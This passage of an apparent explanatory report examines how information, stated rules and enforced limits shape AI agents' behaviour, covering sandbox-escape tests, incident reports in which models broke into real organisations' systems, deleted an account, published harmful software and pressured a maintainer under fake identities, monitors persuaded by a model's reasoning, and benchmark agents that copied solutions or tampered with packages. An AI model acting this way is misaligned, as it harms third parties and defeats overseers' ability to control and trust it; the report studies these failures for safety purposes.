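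Two other benchmarks classify the ways this can happen. *PersistBench* (2026) lists agreement with a stored belief, flattery of the user's identity, and deference to claimed expertise. If the refund agent's profile of a customer says that she works in consumer law, the agent may accept her view that the 30-day limit is invalid, although her job doesn't change the shop's rule. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds the case where a model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. A customer might write "as you promised last week", and the agent might agree although no record of a promise exists.

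Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0. A warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions reduced errors on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly lowered accuracy on a separate test of factual recall. Errors fell to 20.3% when memories were extracted from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, and to 12.8% when summaries of the conversation replaced extraction. Both changes slightly improved factual recall.

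The researchers labelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would include them. As a result, the store often recorded a misconception and its correction as one muddled opinion. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, and would probably get worse as they accumulated.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction or disagreement. The refund agent may need a customer's profile to write a considerate reply, but it doesn't need one to count the days since delivery. The shop could therefore have the agent decide on the refund in a model call without the profile, and add the profile only when the agent writes to the customer.

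## Constraints an agent is told and constraints that are enforced

A shop that leaves a customer's profile out of the refund decision limits the agent by keeping information from it. It can also give the agent a rule, or build a limit into the software that makes the payments. So information can limit an agent in three ways:

- The agent reads a rule. "Pass any refund above £200 to a member of staff" is a stated constraint, meaning a limit that the agent reads about in its context and could break.
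- The agent doesn't know that an option or a fact exists. If the payment tool can issue store credit but its description doesn't mention this, the agent won't normally offer credit.
- The system refuses the action or the data. A payment system that rejects refunds above £200 is an enforced constraint, which holds whatever the model outputs. So is an order database that never returns card numbers.

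Not telling an agent about an option is the least dependable way to keep it from using that option, because the limit ends as soon as the agent finds out. For example, an error message might mention store credit, or the model might try store credit because it learned in training that most shops offer it.

### A refund limit of £200

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a £350 coffee machine that arrived ten days ago. The shop's 30-day rule allows it, but the shop wants staff to approve any refund above £200.

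| | The payment system rejects refunds above £200 | The payment system accepts any amount |
|---|---|---|
| The shop tells the agent about the limit | The agent passes the claim to staff. If it tries to pay anyway, the payment fails. | The agent usually passes the claim to staff but sometimes pays £350. |
| The shop doesn't tell the agent | The agent tries to pay, gets a rejection, and then reports the problem or looks for another way. | The agent pays £350. |

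If the shop neither states nor enforces the limit, the model isn't at fault for paying, because its context would be the same if there were no limit.

If the shop only tells the model the limit, the outcome depends on how often the model breaks it. A model that follows the rule 99% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%, chance of breaking it at least once in 200 claims above £200. This assumes the cases are independent, which they may not be, since a customer who finds a message that gets around the limit can send it again.

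If the shop enforces the limit without telling the agent about it, the agent may promise the refund before the payment fails, and then have to guess why. An agent that mistakes the rejection for a technical fault might make two payments of £175, and a check on single payments would allow both. Telling the agent the limit as well helps it distinguish a rule from a fault.

Telling an agent about a constraint as well as enforcing it carries a risk if the enforcement fails. Suppose a shop tells its agent that the payment system blocks refunds above £200, but the block isn't working. The agent has been told that larger refunds are blocked, not that it mustn't issue them, so if a £350 refund goes through, it may infer that the payment was allowed.

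Anthropic's Siren test gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, and places something useful for the task just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or went outside the sandbox, or tried to, 21% to 32% of the time. The figure fell to about 2% or less when the system instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

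The added text contained both facts and rules, so the result doesn't show whether the models obeyed a prohibition or learned where the boundary was. As Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out, the rates also don't estimate everyday behaviour, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke violations and ran the models without their usual safeguards.

Siren also found large differences between models. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, misused resources from outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios. Its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%, and the later Mythos 5.2 and Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

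### How well agents follow written rules

The τ-bench family of benchmarks, which Yao and colleagues started in 2024, tests agents in a job much like the refund agent's. The agent receives written rules, such as an airline's terms for changing tickets, and tools that read and alter a database. A second language model plays the customer. The benchmark then compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced, so a forbidden refund counts as a failure regardless of how the agent explains it.

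Yao and colleagues also measured consistency, using the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If it succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average over $n$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has only a 43% chance of completing a given task eight times in a row. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its average chance of completing a retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

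Models have since improved a great deal. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 82.0% on the retail tasks and 98.7% on the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. An agent can also fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by looking up the wrong order.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent has broken a rule. In one τ²-bench task, a customer asks to change one of an airline's cheapest tickets. The airline doesn't allow this, so the agent is expected to refuse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket first, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Whether the agent provided good service or evaded the rule depends on why the airline has the rule. The same question arises for an agent that pays £175 twice.

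An agent can also do worse because it follows its instructions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues gave coding agents real software problems with and without a file of instructions about the project. The agents usually did what the files asked, such as running more tests and reading more of the code. But they tended to solve fewer problems with the files than without them, and the files raised costs by more than 20%. Gloaguen and colleagues blame unnecessary requirements and recommend including only essential ones.

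Compliance also depends on which rule it is and how the harness supplies it, as the coding tests described earlier showed.

### Anthropic's test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information, the flag, on another machine.

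Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left access open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get the flag from its fictional target. It then found a real company with almost the same name and broke into that company's systems, in four separate runs. It reached several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
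- Mythos 5 published harmful software to a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

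In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system. The models already had an open connection, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, described them as breaking out of an isolated environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

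Anthropic had told the models about an enforced constraint that didn't exist. The statement didn't forbid anything, whereas a rule such as "do not contact any system outside this list" would still have applied when the barrier turned out to be missing.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a false belief that the prompt had given the models. They were told there was no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looked real wasn't clear evidence that the models had left the exercise. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. It thought a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

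The July report already included evidence against this explanation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, and then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

In September, Anthropic revised its account and attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed.

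In one test of bias, separate copies of the model each saw one tool result from the Mythos 5 incident, without the rest of the context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures for the internal model were 66% and 31% during the period when it debated whether its environment was real.

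Part of this gap may be reasonable. The copies hadn't read the prompt, and anyone told there is no internet should need more evidence before concluding a website is real. The test therefore can't separate bias from justified belief in what Anthropic had said.

Mythos 5's answers to questions are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250, the rate had fallen to about 15%, even though all the evidence the model had gained since then indicated that the internet was real. The rate also fell to nearly zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, so what the model said it believed depended partly on how the harness had summarised its history.

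Even the model's own estimates didn't justify continuing. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%, and when challenged, it lowered this to 1% or 2%. Let $p$ be the probability that a target is real, $H$ the harm of attacking a real one, and $B$ the benefit of continuing if it is simulated. Continuing makes sense only if

$$pH < (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

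If there is a 5% chance that the company is real, going ahead is justified only if breaking into a real company would be less than 19 times as bad as giving up on a test exercise. At 2%, the limit is 49 times. This step only involved registering an account, but the same calculation applies to publishing the software.

### Editing what the models had read

Anthropic also changed the transcripts and reran the models from the same point. For Mythos 5, it added details to the tool results, such as genuine certificate information, that made the internet look more real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% with these details. It went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without them.

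The model stopped using its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish its software in 22% of runs.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of information. The table gives the share of replays in which it still interacted with the real company's system, either by reading data or by doing something more serious:

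| What Anthropic added | Reading only | Changes, scans or attempts to bypass security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made little difference because Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real. Its choice depended instead on the assumption that the company was taking part in the exercise, which the notice and the operator's note contradicted.

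Opus 4.7 could have worked out from the information it already had that it was not authorised to break in. Nobody had told it that it had permission, yet when Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them, although the question added no facts about the company. In replays, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

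Missing information can therefore affect a decision without being the main fault. Opus 4.7 would have stopped if it had seen a note, or if it had been in the habit of asking who had given permission.

The internal research model also lacked the option to stop. Anthropic reran part of its transcript with new instructions saying that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns in every run that started from the point where it lost its target. The early Opus 4.6 did know of a command to abandon the task and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working.

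### Warnings before and after an attack begins

The effect of a rule also depends on how much the model has done since reading it. Anthropic edited Mythos 5's transcript to include a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

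Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The model's earlier actions are part of its context and make it more likely to carry on. The influence of information is hard to separate from the model's disposition because the model supplied some of the misleading information itself.

In a later incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

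Anthropic also replayed this incident. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it was given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real people.

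Timing may explain why a few lines of instructions worked so well in Siren, where the models read them before starting, and so poorly when they came late in these incidents. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation is only plausible, but it suggests that a harness should check permission before the first risky action rather than rely on a later warning.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, independently studied the AISI incident using simulated versions of the test. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results. A lack of information about harm is a poor explanation for these cases, because the model could supply that information itself.

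### The same transcripts with other models

Replaying one model's transcript with another model changes the weights and keeps the context. Anthropic did this at the points just before each model took harmful action, and counted how often the next turn did not go ahead. Some of the figures are approximate readings from charts:

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
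| Mythos 5, committing to its plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model, turning to nearby systems | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, finding the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 never went ahead when given exactly what Mythos 5 had read, so the false statement about the internet can't have determined the decision by itself. But Opus 5 did no better than the original model on the second transcript, so a model that is careful in one context may not be in another. Models also behaved differently in replays of the AISI incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from a point where Mythos 5 did so in 83%.

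These replays are limited because the newer models were continuing another model's actions, and in the three transcripts above they did so for only one turn. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise that models could attempt from the start, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6 and 22% for Opus 4.7. The newest models therefore improved on Mythos 5 but not clearly on the older Opus models.

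Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. A second model ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the tested model also said, this time correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. An agent that attacks only simulated targets does no harm if it can reliably recognise them, but Mythos 5 had shown that it couldn't. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

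Training may also have contributed to the false belief. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that its models have learned to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic also dropped some tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, partly because they seemed to make it lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In simulated tests that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased, the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version with more training to stop at such obstacles averaged about 2.8. But Anthropic hasn't identified any one root cause.

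Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and Anthropic often used language models to classify the results. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and employees. Two METR publications from the autumn cover other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic is separate from its investigation of the incidents.

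### What enforcement would have changed

Whichever of these explanations is right, the models could not have affected an organisation they couldn't reach. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI (2026) holds that such environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

When enforcement relies on a second model's judgement, the information that model receives also matters. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it received the agent's written reasoning, because the claim that everything was simulated persuaded it as well. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results.

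Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning, and the monitor found nothing wrong in the tool calls and results alone.

Anthropic also tested a classifier that can block individual actions. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal model's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

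## Restricted data feeds and decisions made on a partial view

A restricted data feed is a data source that someone deliberately filters, masks, delays, aggregates or cuts off at a date before the agent receives it. It limits what the refund agent can learn, whereas a block on payments limits what the agent can do.

| Restriction | Example for the refund agent | Main purposes | What the agent can no longer tell |
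|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering rows | The lookup returns only the orders of the customer who is writing | Privacy, security | Whether another account has claimed for the same parcel |
| Masking fields | The order record omits the card number and date of birth | Privacy, security, fairness | Whether two accounts share a card |
| Delaying | Stock levels arrive a day late | Cost, since live data is often dearer | Whether a replacement kettle is still in stock |
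| Aggregating | The agent gets the number of past claims instead of the claims themselves | Privacy, cost | Whether five claims concern five faults or one |
| Cutting off at a date | In a test on old claims, the agent gets only records that existed when each claim arrived | Valid testing | How the case turned out |

Restricting a data feed limits only what the agent receives through that feed. The agent may still get the same information from another tool, recall it from its weights, or infer it from the remaining data.

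### Point-in-time feeds

Developers test trading and forecasting agents on historical data so that they don't have to wait for new results. Traders call this a backtest. It requires a point-in-time feed, which gives the agent at each simulated moment only the information that existed then. If the agent can see anything later, the test has look-ahead bias. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) distinguishes between look-ahead bias from retrieved documents and look-ahead bias from the model's training.

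Retrieved records can accidentally include information from after the date of the decision being replayed. Suppose the shop replays last spring's claims, and an order record now includes the line "card reported stolen, 10 April". An agent that handles the 3 April claim with this record will seem better at spotting fraud than it is. The shop has to restore the record as it stood on 3 April. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) sets the same standard for historical data that publishers later revised.

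A timing error of a few hours can create a false profit. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that buys a US share for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised forecast, and bets on a fall after the opposite. With headlines matched to prices by calendar date, and trades made from one market close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01%). With each headline released at its publication time and trades made at the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which the calendar version traded on at a price set before they were published.

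The same mistake helped language-model agents much less. Wang gave them the evening's headlines early but filled their orders at the next opening, after prices had moved, and they gained nothing measurable. Even when Wang measured their returns from the earlier closing price, their trades in the affected shares beat the market by only 0.53% over five days, which could easily be chance. A leak inflates a score only if the agent acts on the leaked information and can trade at the old price.

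Wang also built a check for such leaks. It replaces every price and headline after a cutoff day with random ones and replays the agent's recorded replies. If anything the agent received up to that day changes, the feed is leaking. When the cutoff fell on a day the agent made a decision, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. When cutoffs were set at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

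### Search engines with a date filter

Many forecasting tests rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched for pages dated before each question opened, and a language model graded the pages for later information. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with strong evidence about the outcome, and 41% had a page that gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

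The researchers found four causes:

- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer articles.** An article from 2016 had a sidebar that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

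They then had a model forecast 93 of the questions and measured its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with documents free of later information, and 0.108 with documents that leaked strong evidence. Nearly all the improvement from search came from leaks. The effect on an average question would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so any misreading could affect both.

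Filtering pages more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ranking of results can also leak later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to dates before 2020, that returned an article on the Electoral College. That article is relevant only to someone who knows about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A frozen copy of the web fixes the content of the pages, but a live search engine still ranks them using present-day signals. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid these leaks, but the scores take a long time to arrive.

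### What the model already knows

Even a perfectly restricted data feed can't remove what the model learned in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance.

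In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much such memory might help five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. They compared the agents' returns over six months of 2021, which the model's training covered, and six months of 2024, which it didn't. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. Some of that drop may have other causes, since winners can be easier to pick in one period than in another even if the market rises by the same amount. When the researchers altered or removed key inputs, such as earnings reports and prices, 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This suggests the agents relied on memory, although some of the changes may not have justified a new prediction.

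*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) compared standard models with models designed to exclude later knowledge. The standard models' alpha, the return that general market movements don't explain, fell by more than 15 percentage points outside their training period. The other models performed about equally well in both periods.

Testers often try to avoid the problem by choosing dates after a model's training cutoff, but they may not know the cutoff. *LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on option trading with data from 2025. Only two had a stated cutoff before that year, and the developers of four others had stated no cutoff.

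Telling a model to ignore information is no substitute for withholding it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended and some after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the gap. Harder questions in the later group can't easily explain the remaining gap. On the same questions from the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most of the period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training stopped earlier, scored 0.204, though the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

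The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the leak. Models trained to reason at length made no reference to later events in 98.8% of their reasoning, yet they had larger gaps than the other models. Telling a model to "use only what you knew in 2023" is much like telling the shopping agents to ignore a product's position, because the model may be unable to detect the influence it is supposed to exclude.

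Masking changes the input instead. Wang ran each trading period twice, once with real names and once "blind". Replacing company names and dates wasn't enough for the blind runs, because headlines also mention well-known executives, products and share prices, so Wang masked the people and products too and rescaled the prices.

With these precautions, little skill remained. Across 91 runs of six small and mid-sized models, no run had an alpha distinguishable from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The average is better evidence than any single run, because a single run's alpha has a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points, which could hide even sizeable skill.

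Wang then removed the headlines altogether, which changed the total return by −0.3 points on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). All five models that traded actively had tended to buy the shares with the best news, so they were using the headlines, but the headlines did not measurably improve their returns. A one-line instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets had far more effect, cutting the share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna kept in stocks by 30.3 points.

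### Coding agents that could read the answer

Coding benchmarks also have a form of look-ahead bias. SWE-bench and its successors give an agent a real software project as it was before a particular bug was fixed, and the agent has to fix it. Hidden tests written for the original fix then grade the result. Some of these benchmarks included the project's full version history, which contained the later version with the fix.

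*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes how agents could use the reference number in a task description to find the fixed code in the repository's future history. None of the eight models scored higher when rerun on 300 tasks without that history. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the same leak raised scores on another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, by up to 6.9 points.

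An agent with internet access doesn't need the local history to find a task's official solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the official solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it failed about a third of those tasks. It still solved the other 237, which suggests that it often copied answers it could have worked out.

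In the revised benchmark, the agent's environment can connect only to the model while the agent works, and the project's history contains no fix. Dan and colleagues also grade each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents that couldn't download a fix had tampered with the software packages the project relied on. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the tasks. That score isn't comparable with older ones, because the researchers had also repaired or removed 480 of the 731 original tasks.

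It also does not rule out memory. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models a task's identifier and a few details of the bug, but no access to the code. Each model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark. Each could also recall parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

In finance, *FINCOSMOS* (2026) instead lets agents gather their own data from the open web, then uses programs to check what they collected and fails any run that used information from after the cutoff. Checking afterward suits tests, where a violation only means a lost score. A shop that wants to protect a customer's medical details has to act before the agent reads them.

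### Why withholding a field does not guarantee ignorance

Suppose 10% of the shop's customers belong to a group that the shop doesn't want to influence refunds, such as a religious minority. The shop removes that field from the feed but leaves the postcode. One postcode is home to 60% of the group and 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 customers, that gives:

| | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
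|---|---|---|---|
| Has this postcode | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Has another postcode | 40 | 855 | 895 |

Of the 105 customers with this postcode, 60 are in the group. Seeing the postcode raises the probability that a customer is in the group from 10% to 57%, and seeing any other postcode lowers it to about 4%. The postcode is a proxy, a permitted field that carries information about a forbidden one. The shop doesn't have to supply the percentages, because a language model may have learned in training which groups tend to live in which areas.

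Further records add to the evidence. The postcode moves the odds of group membership from 1:9 to 4:3, because members are 12 times as likely to have it. The customer might also have bought a certain cookbook and once asked for a delivery to avoid a certain day. If each detail is three times as likely for a member, and the two are independent apart from group membership, the odds rise to 4:1 and then 12:1, a probability of 92%. Without the postcode, the two harmless details alone would raise the probability from 10% to 50%.

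Combined records can also identify a person. If a shop has a million customers, 1 in 200 might live in a certain town, 1 in 50 might have bought a kettle that month and 1 in 100 might have complained about the carrier. Provided these three facts are unrelated, on average only one customer fits all of them. Totals can reveal individual figures too. An agent that learns that a street's ten households received £900 in refunds, and that nine of them received £860, can work out that the tenth received £40.

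An agent can learn something from the fact that data is withheld. If a feed hides a customer's history only when there is a fraud investigation, the agent can infer the investigation from the hidden history.

Dropping every proxy would also remove useful information, because the same postcode may explain why parcels keep arriving late. The shop can first train a separate classifier to predict the hidden field from everything in the feed. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could probably infer the field too, but that doesn't show that the inference affects refunds. To find out, the shop can rerun saved cases with only the postcode changed and compare the refund rates. It can also compare real refund rates between the groups, but only if it keeps the group data outside the agent's feed.

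### Ask, search, abstain or guess

Information is often missing because the user unintentionally left it out. If an order has no delivery date, a refund agent can ask the customer, search the carrier's records, pass the case to staff or guess. The customer has a stake in the answer, a search takes time, and staff time costs money, so the best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested how agents handle such gaps. They took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and made either the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses then attempted each version, for 20,160 runs in all:

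- With an unclear goal, agents completed far fewer tasks, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. Some of them had stopped to ask, and nobody answered.
- With unclear context, such as which data source to use, they used an average of 66,600 more tokens but had no more success.
- With unclear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended rules fell by 73.0 points.

The benchmark's compliance figure counts breaches of rules that the agent never received, so it measures the danger of leaving rules out and is weak evidence of the models' willingness to obey. Huang and colleagues also estimated that if every agent that asked a question had received full instructions, many unfinished tasks would have been completed. Most of the violations would have remained, because an agent that has no reason to suspect a rule won't ask about it.

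Agents often don't ask the user for information, even when it is plainly missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, by which time the agent may have based much of its work on a guess.

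Newer models still don't routinely ask for missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Asking didn't reliably help, either. Across runs of the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. This was partly because the simulated users gave answers that contradicted the task 9% of the time.

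Training can change this habit. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a clarifying question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent could reach 100% by questioning every instruction, so the paper also reports how accurately the agent judged whether a question was needed. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was right 83.95% of the time.

### Facts divided among several agents

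When several agents share a job, each may have a partial view even though the group has every fact it needs. Psychologists have studied this in human groups since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks. Every member receives a set of shared facts that favours a wrong option, plus at least one fact that nobody else has. Members don't know which facts the others lack, and the right option becomes clear only when they combine the facts that weren't shared.

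Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use the example of four agents choosing where to evacuate people from a flood. All four know that West City has hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

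On 65 tasks of this kind, groups of agents running the same model chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, across 15 models. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. People have the same difficulty, but the gap was smaller. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% with every fact.

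The researchers then changed how the agents communicated, on 18 of the tasks:

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message automatically includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

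The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly by not sharing them. Asking them to share everything was much less effective than having the harness share it for them. In a separate test on three tasks, that request raised GPT-4.1's score only to 46.7%. Adding a group member told to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

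The researchers selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 failed them when it had only some of the facts and solved them when it had all of them, which probably exaggerates the gap for that model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Real cases also differ because an agent may hold thousands of facts, too many to put in its first message.

### Shared stores and shared errors

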